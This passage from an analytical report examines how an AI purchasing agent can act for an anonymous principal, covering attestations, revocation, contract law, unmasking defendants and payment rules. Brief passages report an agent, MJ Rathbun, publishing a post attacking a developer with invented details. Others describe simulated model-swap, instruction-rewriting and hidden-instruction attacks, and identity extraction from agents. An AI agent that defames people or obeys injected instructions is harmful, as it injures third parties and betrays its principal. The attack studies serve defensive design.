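The following arrangement combines parts of these papers with the 2023 scheme, but none of these papers describes it. Suppose Alice wants an agent to buy a one-year licence for map data from a European company and pay at the end of the month. She is willing to spend up to €5,000 and doesn't want to give her name.

1. *Make a key.* Alice's software creates a key pair for the agent. The private key stays where the agent runs, and the public key goes to Mesa. Mesa sends a random number for the agent to sign, which shows that the agent holds the private key.
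2. *Authorise the agent.* Alice logs in to Mesa and signs a mandate, which states that this key may order map data for up to €5,000 until 31 March 2027. The mandate does the work of the delegation token, but the seller never sees it.
3. *Attest.* Mesa writes a plain attestation with Alice's name, the agent's public key, the limits and the expiry date. In the blinded version, the key takes the name's place. Both versions state that a verified member has authorised the agent.
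4. *Countersign.* Hale Price compares the two versions with each other and with Alice's mandate, files everything, and countersigns the blinded attestation.
5. *Order.* The seller makes an offer and gives it an order number. The agent signs a text that contains this number, the seller's name, the product, the price of €4,000, the date, and a hash of the blinded attestation.
6. *Check and keep.* The seller checks all three signatures, the spending limit and the expiry date, and asks whether Mesa has revoked the attestation. It keeps the signed order and the attestation.

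If Alice doesn't pay, the seller sends both documents to Hale Price, and the firm looks up the key in its archive. The plain attestation shows that Alice authorised the key, and the agent's signature shows that whoever controlled the key placed the order. They don't show that she wanted these particular maps, and whether she must pay for them anyway is a question of law.

Hardjono and Pentland's proposal for attested social media handles is a precedent for replacing the name with a key. A key is better than a handle because only the holder of the private key can sign with the key, whereas anybody can type @mapsbyalice. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) similarly identify each agent that works across organisations by the SHA-256 hash of its public key, so nobody can pick an identifier that belongs to another agent. A dishonest employee who copies Alice's attestation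 also can't use it to place new orders without the private key.

The law firm needs to see Alice's mandate because it would otherwise have only Mesa's word that she authorised anything. A corrupt employee at Mesa could attach her name to an agent she had never heard of. The mandate prevents this if Hale Price got Alice's public key directly from her, not from Mesa.

The limits in Alice's mandate are hard to enforce. South and colleagues recommend precise, machine-readable permissions because people and programs interpret ordinary language differently. Alice's mandate allows "map data", and a seller of satellite photographs might honestly believe that these qualify. A list of product codes would remove the ambiguity. The €5,000 total is a bigger problem because each seller sees only its own orders. If the agent placed a €4,000 order with each of two sellers, each seller would see an order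 within the limit, but Alice would have spent €8,000. Mesa could keep a running total, but it would then learn about every purchase. A separate attestation for each seller, with its own limit, is simpler and more private.

### Signing sessions, calls or messages

The agent in this example signs only its order. He et al. describe options ranging from signing once, when the agent connects, to signing every message.

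| What the agent signs | What the seller can prove later | When revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The start of a session | That the agent connected | At the next connection |
| Each call, such as an order | What the agent ordered | At the next call |
| Each message | Everything the agent wrote | At the next message |

The last column assumes that the seller checks for revocation whenever it checks a signature.

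If the agent signs only at the start of a session, the seller's evidence of what the agent ordered is the seller's own log, which the seller could have altered. Suppose the agent and the seller exchange 30 messages about the licence, and the agent promises that Alice won't resell the maps. If the agent signed only the order, the seller could prove the €4,000 price but not the promise, unless the order repeated it. Signing every message would solve this and add little computing time. Nguyen and Husain measured about 174 microseconds of overhead per request for their whole set of checks, so 30 messages would take about five milliseconds.

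Privacy is a better reason to sign less. A seller with a signed copy of the whole negotiation can prove to anyone what the agent wrote, including any remark about why its principal wants the maps. He et al. also warn that signing in smaller units gives a service more records that it can link to the same agent. For purchases, the best compromise is probably to sign each order, with all the agreed terms included. For other activities, the right unit to sign is less obvious. Chan et al. think tying every mouse click to an agent is infeasible, and ask whether groups of actions would be a better choice.

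The choice also determines how quickly Alice can stop an agent. Suppose she notices at 10:00 that it is behaving oddly and tells Mesa to revoke its attestation. If a seller checked the attestation only when the agent connected at 9:00, and the session lasts until 17:00, the agent can keep ordering for seven hours. If the seller checks at every order, the agent's next order fails.

If sellers checked with Hale Price at every order, the firm would learn where the agent shops. The firm could instead publish a list of revoked serial numbers for all sellers to download every 15 minutes. A revoked agent could then keep ordering for at most 15 more minutes, provided Mesa reports revocations to the firm at once. The seller should keep dated proof of its check, because someone who has stolen the key could backdate an order.

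### Half a million countersignatures

Since sellers could recognise Alice by a reused key, her agent needs a new key and a new attestation for each counterparty. The agent can generate keys easily, but Hale Price has to countersign every attestation. If Mesa has 10,000 members and each member's agents meet 50 new counterparties a month, Hale Price must countersign 500,000 attestations a month.

At one minute each, this would take more than 8,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 52 people. A computer that needed a millisecond for each would finish in under ten minutes. The firm would therefore automate the check, and no lawyer would look at an ordinary attestation. The number would multiply if attestations expired quickly so that nobody had to ask about revocation. If each attestation lasted one day and agents dealt with the same counterparties every day for a month, the firm would have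 to countersign 15 million.

Automating the countersignature changes its value. Hardjono and Pentland compare the law firm to a notary, and part of a notary's value is that they may notice in person that the signer seems confused or frightened. A program compares hashes more reliably than a tired lawyer, but it detects only what it has been programmed to detect. Hale Price could program it to reject attestations that mention an employer, or to flag a member who asks for 400 in a day. An automatic check also looks even less like legal advice, so it does not strengthen the already weak claim to attorney-client privilege.

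Even when countersigning is automated, Hale Price holds a copy that Mesa cannot alter or delete, so the firm can still find Alice if Mesa goes bankrupt or refuses to cooperate. Hale Price has also promised to answer inquiries. The countersignature therefore shows a seller that a record exists and whom to contact about it, but not that a lawyer has examined the customer.

If the firm wants to add human judgement, it would do better to add it when members join. Verifying 10,000 members at 30 minutes each would take a lawyer 5,000 hours, but only once. The Chinese registry also verifies a person's identity once and afterwards only links each new agent to that person. However, Hale Price would then be vouching for members' identities, which the 2023 scheme leaves to the cooperative, and it would presumably charge for the risk.

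The version of the scheme in which the law firm holds an opening key doesn't need a countersignature for each seller. Its cryptography is harder, but it could become worthwhile much sooner with agents than with human shoppers.

### Sub-agents and stolen keys

Alice's agent might start one sub-agent to compare prices and another to place orders. In the Chinese registry, sub-agents can share their parent's key. He and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a signature then shows that one of the group acted, but not which one. That may be enough for the seller, since the signature still leads to Alice. But Alice can't tell from the signature which sub-agent ordered the wrong maps, and she can't revoke the key without stopping them all.

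Sharing of this kind is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and only 21.9% treat agents as separate identities. It would be safer to give each sub-agent its own key and have the parent sign a narrower permission, such as one order of up to €4,000 within the next hour. Otsuka and colleagues argue that each handover should narrow the permissions, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several handovers. Even with such a standard, two sub-agents with limits of €4,000 each could together exceed their parent's €5,000 limit.

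A thief who copies an agent's private key can place orders in the agent's name until Alice notices, and the evidence will point to her. A chip that signs without releasing the key makes the key much harder to copy, though an attacker who controls the agent's server can still have the chip sign. Agents are also easy to copy. Otsuka and colleagues note that nobody can enforce a rule that only one copy of an agent runs unless the agent is tied to particular hardware.

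An attacker may be able to change what an agent does without stealing its key. Nguyen and Husain simulated attacks in which somebody swapped an agent's model or rewrote its instructions, which left its key and certificate valid. Without defences, the model swap always succeeded, and agents refused the rewritten instructions only 27% of the time. Their remedy is to record the approved model, tools and a hash of the instructions, and compare what the agent is running with that record. This stopped every attack of both kinds, but it doesn't catch harmful instructions hidden in something the agent reads, such as a seller's product page. Across all 14 kinds of attack they tried, their full set of defences raised the share stopped from 43% to 84%.

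Alice could not adopt this remedy unchanged, because every seller would receive the same hash of her agent's instructions and could recognise her by it despite the fresh keys. The company that hosts the agent could instead make the comparison and attest only that the agent is running an approved setup, but the seller would then have to trust the host.

For large orders, Alice could consent directly. *Cryptographically Secure Digital Consent*, by Durak, Talayhan and Vaudenay, describes a system in which a user consents to one specific action at a time. An identity manager confirms who the user is, and an online service carries out the order and keeps the consent as evidence. The paper calls this service the agent, although it needn't involve AI. An attacker would have to compromise both the identity manager and the service to forge a consent. The design doesn't provide unlinkability, so the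 two could match their records of Alice's request. She also wouldn't want to approve every €5 purchase, and South and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests start to grant them without reading. If she were asked only about orders above €1,000 or so, she would approve the map licence herself and leave small purchases to her AI agent.

### Rented names

Even if every signature is genuine, the chain can lead to a straw principal, which is He and colleagues' term for someone the real operator has paid, coerced or impersonated. Since Mesa verifies a member only once, one straw member could authorise any number of agents.

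*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes that a person vouch for each program that visits a website. It cites Idena, a network that tested whether its users were human, as a warning. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts, and most of the hidden pools behind this were run by people who, at best, paid participants for access to their keys. The proposal limits how many identities each person can have per site in a given period, which makes rented identities scarcer but doesn't prevent renting. Mesa could set a similar limit because it knows which attestations belong to which member, though a seller would have to trust that Mesa enforces it.

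### Actions outside the signed channel

A signature covers only what passes through a channel that requires one. For anything else, as He and colleagues acknowledge, a victim needs ordinary evidence. If GitHub had required signatures, MJ Rathbun's comment on the rejected code would have carried one, but the blog post attacking Shambaugh would have been unsigned unless the blog's host required signatures too. The comment did link to the post, however. If the comment had been signed, that link would have been good evidence that the same agent was behind both, and reason enough to write to a law firm.

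A seller can have the same difficulty. If Alice's agent overloads the company's website while comparing prices and then places a properly signed order, the signature does not show that the agent caused the overload. The company would have to show from its server logs that the overload and the order came from the same agent.

### Purchases that identify the buyer

An agent can also reveal its principal through what it does. He and colleagues cite an agent that books one household's appointments and another that trades one firm's inventory, and conclude that no identity system can prevent this. In *Private Again*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe how an agent could use a single-use card and a parcel locker to shop without revealing its principal. They warn that a device fingerprint (the combination of settings that makes a computer recognisable) might still undo the anonymity.

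Alice's choice of maps may be enough to identify her. If she orders detailed maps of three neighbouring valleys a week after her company applied to build a wind farm there, the seller can look up the application in a public planning register and make a good guess at who she is. She could buy maps of the whole region to hide which valleys interest her, but that would probably cost more. Mesa could also buy one licence for several members, so that the seller would deal with Mesa and wouldn't need to know about Alice.

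The seller might also ask the agent whom it is working for. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers can extract information from agents, and an agent that can read Alice's email may well reveal her name. To prevent this, Alice should run this agent without access to her email, calendar or anything else that identifies her.

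## How would a wronged counterparty get through to the principal?

Suppose that a month after the due date, the Dutch company that sold the map licence still hasn't received its €4,000. It has the agent's signed order, the blinded attestation and the address of Hale Price, which in this example is a law firm in Arizona. It doesn't have Alice's name, and may not want it if somebody pays the bill.

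### A letter to the law firm

The seller sends Hale Price copies of the order and the attestation, and the firm forwards the complaint to Alice or to Mesa, her data cooperative. The seller needs no lawyer for this, and the firm discloses nothing. If Alice forgot to pay, she can send the money to the firm's client account, and the firm can pay the seller, much as Alva Baird sent the tax authorities a cheque for clients he didn't name.

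If Alice disputes the bill, a lawyer can negotiate for her and sign a settlement on behalf of "the holder of the attestation". If the seller agrees to accept €2,500 for a shorter licence, it should insist on payment at signing, because a promise of five monthly instalments would again leave it with a claim against someone it can't identify. If Hale Price represents only Mesa, Alice would need her own lawyer or have to let Mesa negotiate for her.

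Alice can also ignore the letter. Hardjono and Pentland give the firm no means of making a member answer. Mesa could stop giving her new attestations until she responds, and a member whose agents need fresh attestations every day would soon notice. Mesa's bylaws would have to allow this. The firm should also publish a deadline for replies, perhaps 14 days, so that the seller knows when to stop waiting.

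### Does Alice owe the money?

Alice may reply that she never wanted these maps. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals trying to escape a contract typically argue that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The first argument sounds strong when the agent is software. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the standard American definition of agency, a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. A program can't consent, so Alice's software is not her agent in the legal sense.

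She probably has to pay anyway, because lawmakers have mostly treated such software as a tool of whoever uses it. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 American states have adopted. Under that law, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A claimant can use any kind of evidence to prove that an electronic record was somebody's act, including evidence that a security procedure worked. The signatures on the map order are good evidence of this kind.

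The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound. Baker McKenzie (2026) observes that this leaves courts room to decide when an action is attributable. A Senate bill, S. 5051, would let people appoint AI agents to act for them on certain online platforms, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the bill does not settle when an agent binds its user.

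The most detailed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted in 2024 for countries to copy into their own law and published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). If the parties have agreed how to attribute a system's actions, their agreement governs. Otherwise, an action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. According to the guide, this is the person with the strongest link to the action, judged by factors such as who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited. Alice chose the agent, set its limits and stood to use the maps, so the order is hers.

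An optional article protects Alice against obvious malfunctions. The seller can't rely on an order that she could not reasonably have expected if the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An order for 4,000 identical licences at €1 each might qualify, but an order for satellite photographs instead of drawn maps probably wouldn't. Singapore's Court of Appeal took a stricter approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange caused automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The court refused to undo the trades as mistakes, because the programmer on the winning side had not known that the other traders would be trading in error.

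Private instructions would not help Alice much either. Under the Restatement, a principal whose existence was hidden can't rely on instructions that gave the agent less authority than a third party would reasonably have assumed. The same reasoning should apply if Alice told her agent not to buy satellite photographs but had Mesa attest that the agent could buy "map data".

The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2026) is preparing to merge it with five earlier texts on electronic commerce, which countries have adopted unevenly. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) expect legislation to take time and offer draft clauses that businesses can use now. Under the basic clause, each business bears the legal effects of what its own system does. The parties then choose how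 to handle unexpected outcomes. One version releases the user automatically, and another does so only after a prompt objection.

A buyer's agent that meets a seller for the first time would have to accept such a clause itself, and its acceptance is no use if Alice denies that it could accept anything for her. It would be safer to put the clause in the attestation, which Alice authorised before the agent started shopping. Pinsent Masons similarly advises retailers to cover purchases by AI agents in their standard terms, because an agent's authority may be difficult to establish afterwards.

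These rules decide whether the person behind an order must answer for it. They don't tell the seller who that person is.

### Serving papers on an unnamed client

If Alice still refuses to pay, the seller can sue, and it then has to serve her with the papers. Alice would have to separately authorize Hale Price to accept them, because its role as the contact for legal inquiries doesn't include that authority. American courts don't assume that a lawyer may accept a lawsuit merely because the lawyer represents the defendant.

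The parties can agree in advance on how a claim will reach the principal. In *National Equipment Rental v. Szukhent* (1964), two Michigan farmers had leased equipment on a printed form that appointed a woman in New York, whom they had never met, to receive any lawsuit for them. The US Supreme Court held that the leasing company had validly served them through her, partly because she had forwarded the papers promptly. English court rules also let the parties to a contract agree where and how a claimant may serve a claim about it.

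The appointment should be a term of the order as well as an arrangement between Alice and the firm. Otherwise, Alice could dismiss Hale Price as soon as she heard about the lawsuit, because under the Restatement a principal can generally revoke an agent's authority whatever the two have agreed. The Restatement makes an exception for a power that secures a duty owed to somebody else, and a careful lawyer might draft the appointment to fit it. The appointment should also outlast the attestation, since a dispute may begin long after it expires.

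Unlike the farmers, whose names were on the lease, Alice is not named on the order. The UK Supreme Court considered unnamed defendants in *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance* (2019). A driver had hit Bridget Cameron's car and fled, and the other car was insured in the name of somebody who probably didn't exist. Cameron tried to sue "the person unknown" who had been driving. The court refused, because nobody could serve the driver or expect the driver to learn of the lawsuit. But it distinguished such people from unnamed defendants whom a claimant can describe and reach, such as squatters in a particular building.

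Alice is more like the squatters than the driver, because "the holder of this attestation" describes one person and papers left with Hale Price should reach her. An English court might therefore let the case begin without her name. American courts usually treat "John Doe" as a placeholder until the claimant learns who the defendant is, though lawyers regularly appear for anonymous defendants to oppose disclosure of their identities.

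If Alice is served with court papers and doesn't respond, the court can enter judgment for the seller. But to collect, the seller needs either her name or money that somebody has already set aside, because no bank will freeze the account of "the holder of this attestation".

### Asking a court for the name

In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed defendant as "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena whoever knows the defendant's name. The seller could subpoena Mesa instead of Hale Price to avoid any argument about attorney-client privilege. Once the seller has the name, it amends its complaint and serves Alice. Federal courts hear a contract dispute of this kind only if it involves more than $75,000, so the seller would have to use a state court. Illinois has a separate procedure for identifying a defendant before suing, and an order under that procedure expires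 after 60 days unless the court extends it.

The claimant has to show most when the anonymous person's speech is at issue. In *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3* (2001), a software company wanted Yahoo to identify people who had criticised it on a message board. A New Jersey appeals court set out what a claimant must do:

1. Try to notify the anonymous person, for example by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a response.
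2. Identify the exact statements that it complains about.
3. Produce enough evidence to support each element of its claim.
4. Persuade the court that the strength of the case and the need for the name outweigh the right to speak anonymously.

Dendrite did not get the name, because it had not shown that the posts harmed it. Many other states have adopted this test or something close to it. If Shambaugh had sued over the MJ Rathbun post, he could easily have left a notice on the agent's GitHub page and quoted the post. The accusation of ego was probably opinion, which American defamation law protects, but some of the invented details might have been false statements of fact. He would also have needed evidence of harm, and in many states he would have had only a year to sue.

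An unpaid order involves hardly any speech, so the map seller should have an easier time. In *Sony Music v. Does 1–40* (2004), a case about people who shared music files, a federal court in New York used a lighter test. The court considered how concrete the claim was, how specific the request was, whether the claimant could find the name elsewhere, how much it needed the name and how much privacy the users could expect. A signed order and an unpaid invoice would probably satisfy this test.

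English courts can use a *Norwich Pharmacal order* to make a third party identify an alleged wrongdoer. The order is named after a company that owned the patent on an animal-feed additive. Unknown importers were infringing the patent, and the customs authorities knew who they were. In 1973, the House of Lords ordered the authorities to disclose the names, although the authorities had done nothing wrong. A claimant must show an arguable wrong, which can be a breach of contract, and a need for the information to seek redress. The third party must have been mixed up in the wrong, even innocently, and must be likely to have the information. The court then decides whether disclosure would be proportionate.

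Mesa and Hale Price would probably count as mixed up in Alice's default, since the seller relied on their signatures when giving her credit. Their best defence would be that the seller doesn't need her name. A judge might well agree if the firm had accepted the lawsuit for her and held enough money to pay the claim. A principal who is easy to reach through the firm therefore has a better chance of staying unnamed.

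Both routes are expensive for a €4,000 claim. At €300 an hour, that sum buys about 13 hours of a lawyer's time, and a contested application can easily take longer. In England, the applicant usually also has to pay the respondent's costs and then try to recover them from the wrongdoer. Small claims courts are cheaper but poorly suited to identifying people. California's small claims courts accept claims of up to $6,250 from companies, but they don't allow pre-trial discovery, which is when a claimant would normally demand the name.

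### Claims from another country

In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) argue that a wronged party needs a legal system to invoke as well as somebody to find. They want every agent transaction tied to a particular jurisdiction. The Dutch seller's case shows the need for this, because a Dutch court can't simply order an Arizona law firm to open its archive.

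The seller can use a US statute, section 1782, which lets someone ask a federal court for evidence from a person in its district for use in a foreign lawsuit. The suit need not have started, as long as the claimant reasonably expects to bring it, and the $75,000 minimum does not apply. Japanese claimants have used the statute to identify anonymous online critics. But the judge can refuse, and the seller would need an American lawyer as well as its Dutch one. Since 2022, English courts have had a specific rule that allows claimants to bring *Norwich Pharmacal* applications against respondents abroad, but a foreign firm may still ignore the order.

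Serving legal papers abroad through official channels can take months, but a local representative who accepts them can avoid this delay. In *Volkswagenwerk v. Schlunk* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the treaty on serving papers abroad didn't apply when a claimant had validly served a German company through its American subsidiary. Dutch law lets the parties to a contract choose an address for legal papers, so Mesa could arrange such an address in the Netherlands for members whose agents often buy there.

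The seller would then have to enforce a Dutch judgment in the United States, which has no general treaty on recognising foreign judgments. Arbitration awards are easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention and agreed to enforce one another's awards. An arbitrator could also learn Alice's name without passing it on. But if she refuses to comply with the award, the seller again needs either her name or a fund to claim against.

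### The missing defendant

If the buying agent had been human, the seller could usually have sued the agent as well as the principal. American agency law calls a principal *unidentified* if the seller knows there is one but doesn't know who it is, and *undisclosed* if the seller doesn't suspect there is one. Section 6.02 of the Restatement makes the agent a party to a contract for an unidentified principal unless the agent and the seller agree otherwise. Section 6.03 makes the agent a party when the principal is undisclosed. In both cases, the principal is normally bound too.

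Suppose an art dealer bids €4,000 for a drawing "on behalf of a client" and the client never pays. The auction house can sue the dealer. It couldn't judge whether an unnamed client could pay, so the law assumes that it relied at least partly on the dealer. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that human agents implicitly promise that they have authority, and a third party can sue them if they lack it.

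Alice is an unidentified principal, because the seller knows from the attestation that somebody is behind the agent, but not who. Ordinarily, the law compensates the seller for not knowing the principal by making the agent a second debtor. That doesn't help here, because Alice's agent is software, which has no money and can't be sued. Riedl and Desai give the example of bots that book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has no recourse except perhaps against the bot's developer, if it can work out who that is.

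Mesa and Hale Price don't automatically owe the €4,000, because neither places the order. If Mesa bought the licence in its own name for an unnamed member, it would be in the dealer's position and would owe the money.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes the more drastic remedy of having AI agents act through registered companies called A-corps. Claimants would then always have a legal person to sue, but they could collect on a judgment only if the company had assets.

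### Deposits, insurance and guarantees

Riedl and Desai write that a seller needs information about the principal's identity or about a financial guarantor. If someone reliable has promised to pay, the seller doesn't need the principal's name. That promise could take several forms, but the 2023 scheme includes none of them.

| Arrangement | Who pays the seller | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Whoever holds Alice's money | It ties up money and covers losses only up to its amount |
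| Insurance | An insurer | The policy may exclude deliberate harm or require a judgment first |
| Guarantee by Mesa | Mesa, which then recovers the money from Alice | Honest members pay if Alice can't |
| Guarantee by Hale Price | The law firm, which then recovers the money from Alice | The firm becomes a creditor of someone it may represent |

A deposit is the simplest option. Setting aside €4,000 for 60 days would cost Alice about €33 in lost interest at 5% a year. But if her agents met 50 new sellers a month and each seller wanted a €1,000 deposit for 60 days, she would have about €100,000 locked up. Somebody neutral also has to decide disputes, because a seller who could take the deposit on demand would be tempted to invent complaints. Hale Price works for Mesa, so isn't neutral.

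Insurance requires less money up front. Chan and colleagues mention that insurers might assume responsibility for some of an agent's actions. If one order in 200 went unpaid, covering a €4,000 order would cost about €20 plus the insurer's expenses and profit. The terms of the policy matter a great deal. In Cameron's case, the insurer had to pay her only if she got a judgment against the driver, and she couldn't get one because she couldn't serve the driver. A policy for anonymous agents should instead pay on proof of a signed order, delivery and an unpaid invoice.

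A guarantee by Mesa is probably the best choice for ordinary purchases, because Mesa already knows who Alice is and can pursue her itself. If each of its 10,000 members paid €50 into a fund, the €500,000 would cover 125 unpaid orders of €4,000, even if Mesa never recovered anything. The fund would also give members a reason to want strict admission rules. Mesa would have to check whether regulators considered this insurance, which normally requires a licence.

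### Small claims

The obvious objection to relying on courts is that people with small claims can't afford them. Suppose, as a rough example, that the seller would spend €3,000 in unrecoverable costs to unmask and sue Alice, and would then have a 60% chance of collecting the debt. On a €4,000 claim, it would collect €2,400 on average, €600 less than it spent. Unmasking would be worthwhile only for claims above €5,000, since 60% of €5,000 is €3,000.

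Now suppose that Alice had left a €1,000 deposit, and that an arbitrator charged the seller €50 and would award it the deposit nine times out of ten. The seller's expected gain would be €850, so even a deposit that covers a quarter of the bill is better for this seller than a right to learn Alice's name. With a full deposit of €4,000, the expected gain would be €3,550. On a €50,000 claim, the seller would do best to take the €1,000 and then go to court for the rest.

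So the objection is right about court-ordered disclosure, but the scheme can largely answer it by paying small claims without disclosure. Inexpensive tribunals can handle these disputes. In 2024, an online tribunal in British Columbia awarded a passenger about C$800 after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed him about a discount, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. That passenger knew which airline to name, but a tribunal that could order payment from Mesa's fund would not need to know which member was behind the agent.

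This answer works less well for people who never chose to deal with the agent. A seller can refuse an order that comes without a deposit, but, as *How to Count AIs* points out, a pedestrian struck by an AI-operated vehicle has no such chance. The paper therefore argues that the law should eventually require agents that act in public to register. Britain dealt with a similar problem on its roads by requiring drivers to carry insurance and making insurers fund the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates victims of untraced drivers. Cameron could have claimed from it without knowing who hit her.

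Shambaugh wanted an explanation and wanted the agent to stop, so money would not have helped him much. For someone in his position, a letter to the firm may achieve more than a lawsuit if Mesa is willing to revoke the agent's attestation while it waits for the principal to answer.

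## Do payment rules allow the payer behind an agent to stay unnamed?

Alice could have avoided the dispute over the €4,000 map licence by having her agent pay when it ordered. But a payment can reveal her name even if the attestation hides it. Rules against money laundering generally require the company that moves her money to know who she is, and often to give her name to the company that receives it for the seller. The rules seldom require the seller to know her name, so her privacy depends a good deal on how she pays.

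### The Travel Rule

The *Travel Rule* requires banks, crypto exchanges and other payment providers to pass on details of the sender and recipient with a transfer, so that investigators can trace the money. The international standard is Recommendation 16 of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Each country writes its own version into law.

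| Rule | Transfer | What the sender's provider must send |
|---|---|---|
| FATF, as revised in 2025 | Cross-border, from $1,000 or €1,000 | Both names and account numbers, the sender's address and date of birth, and the recipient's country and town |
| FATF, as revised in 2025 | Cross-border, smaller amounts | Both names and account numbers |
| FATF, as revised in 2025 | Domestic | The sender's account number, if the other details can follow within three business days |
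| EU | Crypto, any amount | Both names and account numbers or blockchain addresses, plus the sender's address and identity numbers, or date and place of birth |
| EU | Bank transfer within the EU | Both account numbers, with the names to follow on request within three working days |
| US | $3,000 or more | The sender's name, address and account number, and the recipient's if the provider has them |

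FATF (2025) agreed the revision in June 2025 and expects countries to apply it by the end of 2030. The older text already required both names but let the provider choose how else to describe the sender, for example by a customer number. According to Mayer Brown's *FATF Revises AML Standards For Certain Funds Transfers* (2025), customer and national identity numbers no longer count towards the minimum. Under FATF's *Draft Recommendation 16 Guidance for consultation*, which is not yet final, countries are to treat every crypto transfer as cross-border, even one between two exchanges in the same city.

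In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) sets the rule. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that the agency has withdrawn a six-year-old proposal to lower the rule's threshold for cross-border payments and explicitly include crypto. FinCEN has long held that the existing rule already covers crypto exchanges.

### The 2023 proposal

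Hardjono and Pentland suggest that countersigned attestations could be a "short-term solution" for crypto exchanges that must comply with the Travel Rule. Alice would give her exchange a blinded attestation and ask it to send crypto to the seller's exchange. The seller's exchange would request a copy of the attestation over a direct, secure connection. It could then ask the law firm, Hale Price, to identify Alice, and the firm might do so if the two were in compatible jurisdictions.

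Leaving the payer unnamed doesn't satisfy the rules as written. The European Union's regulation on transfers requires the name to arrive before the crypto or at the same time, and the sending exchange may not carry out the transfer otherwise. For US transfers above $3,000, FinCEN's *Funds "Travel" Regulations* (2010) prohibits code names and pseudonyms and requires the provider to use the customer's true name, so leaving the name blank probably isn't allowed either.

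Alice's exchange would also already know her name, because it has to identify its customers. The attestation would therefore hide from the second exchange a name that the first exchange has to give it.

An EU exchange that receives a transfer without the sender's name must either reject it or get the missing details before it releases the money. So the seller's exchange could accept Alice's payment if it first got her name from Hale Price. Hardjono and Pentland make asking for the name optional, but here the exchange would have to ask, and Hale Price would have to answer, for every payment. This would not work for long, because the exchange must eventually restrict or drop a partner that repeatedly leaves names out.

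Hardjono and Pentland worried that criminals could read names and addresses on a public blockchain. The EU regulation deals with this more simply by letting exchanges send the details separately from the transfer, as long as they do so securely and on time. The two exchanges then know who Alice is, but people who look at the blockchain do not.

### When a name on request is enough

For some bank transfers, the rules require the payer's name only on request. If Alice and the seller both had bank accounts in the EU, the two banks would need to exchange only account numbers at first. FATF allows the same for domestic transfers and treats the European Economic Area as one country for this purpose.

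This allowance is narrower than the promise in the 2023 scheme. Alice's bank must give her name to the seller's bank within three working days of a request, even if the seller's bank doesn't show that she did anything wrong. An American lawyer would normally need Alice's consent to answer such a request, and if she wanted to resist a subpoena, the lawyer would have to raise every reasonable objection to it. FATF wants basic information to be "immediately available" to law enforcement, and the lawyer's duty to object would make that difficult.

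If Hale Price promised, with Alice's advance consent, to answer every request from a bank within three days, the law firm would add only a delay. FATF lets a bank supply the payer's details "by other means", such as a central database, but Alice's bank already has her name and can answer the request itself. The allowance doesn't help with crypto either, since FATF classes all crypto transfers as cross-border and the EU requires the name up front.

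### Known to the bank, hidden from the seller

The Travel Rule governs what information one payment provider gives another, but it doesn't entitle the seller to that information. The EU regulation prohibits providers from using data they collect under it for commercial purposes, so the seller's exchange could not sell Alice's name to a marketing department. If she defaulted on another bill, the seller would need a court order or her consent to get her name from a provider.

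When Alice pays by ordinary euro transfer, her name normally appears on the recipient's bank statement. A card payment can reveal much less. FATF and the EU exempt card purchases of goods and services from the full rule if the card number accompanies the payment, and FinCEN exempts point-of-sale payments. The card issuer knows who Alice is, but none of these rules requires it to tell the seller. Online shops often ask for a billing name and address anyway to guard against fraud.

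| How Alice pays | Who must know her name | What the seller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Euro bank transfer | Her bank, and the seller's bank if it asks | Usually her name |
| Card | The card issuer | A card number or a substitute for it, and whatever the checkout asks for |
| Crypto between two exchanges | Both exchanges | A blockchain address, unless its exchange shows more |
| Crypto from her own wallet to the seller's own wallet | Possibly nobody | A blockchain address |
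| Mesa buys the licence and pays | Mesa, her data cooperative | Mesa's name |

The last arrangement works if Mesa is the buyer and pays from its own account. If Mesa only forwards members' money, American regulators may treat it as a money transmitter. Under FinCEN's guidance, a money transmitter can combine several customers' payments into one bank transfer under its own name, but it must still send each customer's details to the transmitter at the other end.

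Other laws can require the seller to know who is buying. Sanctions law forbids American and European companies to deal with listed people, and a seller can't check an unnamed customer against the list. Mesa could attest that it has checked the customer, but in the United States a seller can be liable for a violation even if it didn't know about it. EU tax law requires most invoices to business customers to state the customer's full name and address. If Alice is buying maps for her wind-farm company, the Dutch seller probably can't issue a proper €4,000 invoice that identifies the customer only as the holder of attestation 20418.

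### What agent payment systems reveal

Several companies launched payment systems for AI agents in 2025, and all of them can keep a card number from the seller without the blinded attestation. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), published that September, the buyer signs a mandate that specifies what the agent may buy, and a separate *credentials provider* manages the payment details. The data format lets a merchant ask for the payer's name, email address and phone number but doesn't make them compulsory. The first version of the specification also calls for the signed shopping cart to include a verifiable identity for the user. That could presumably be a key backed by a blinded attestation instead of a legal name, though Google does not describe this.

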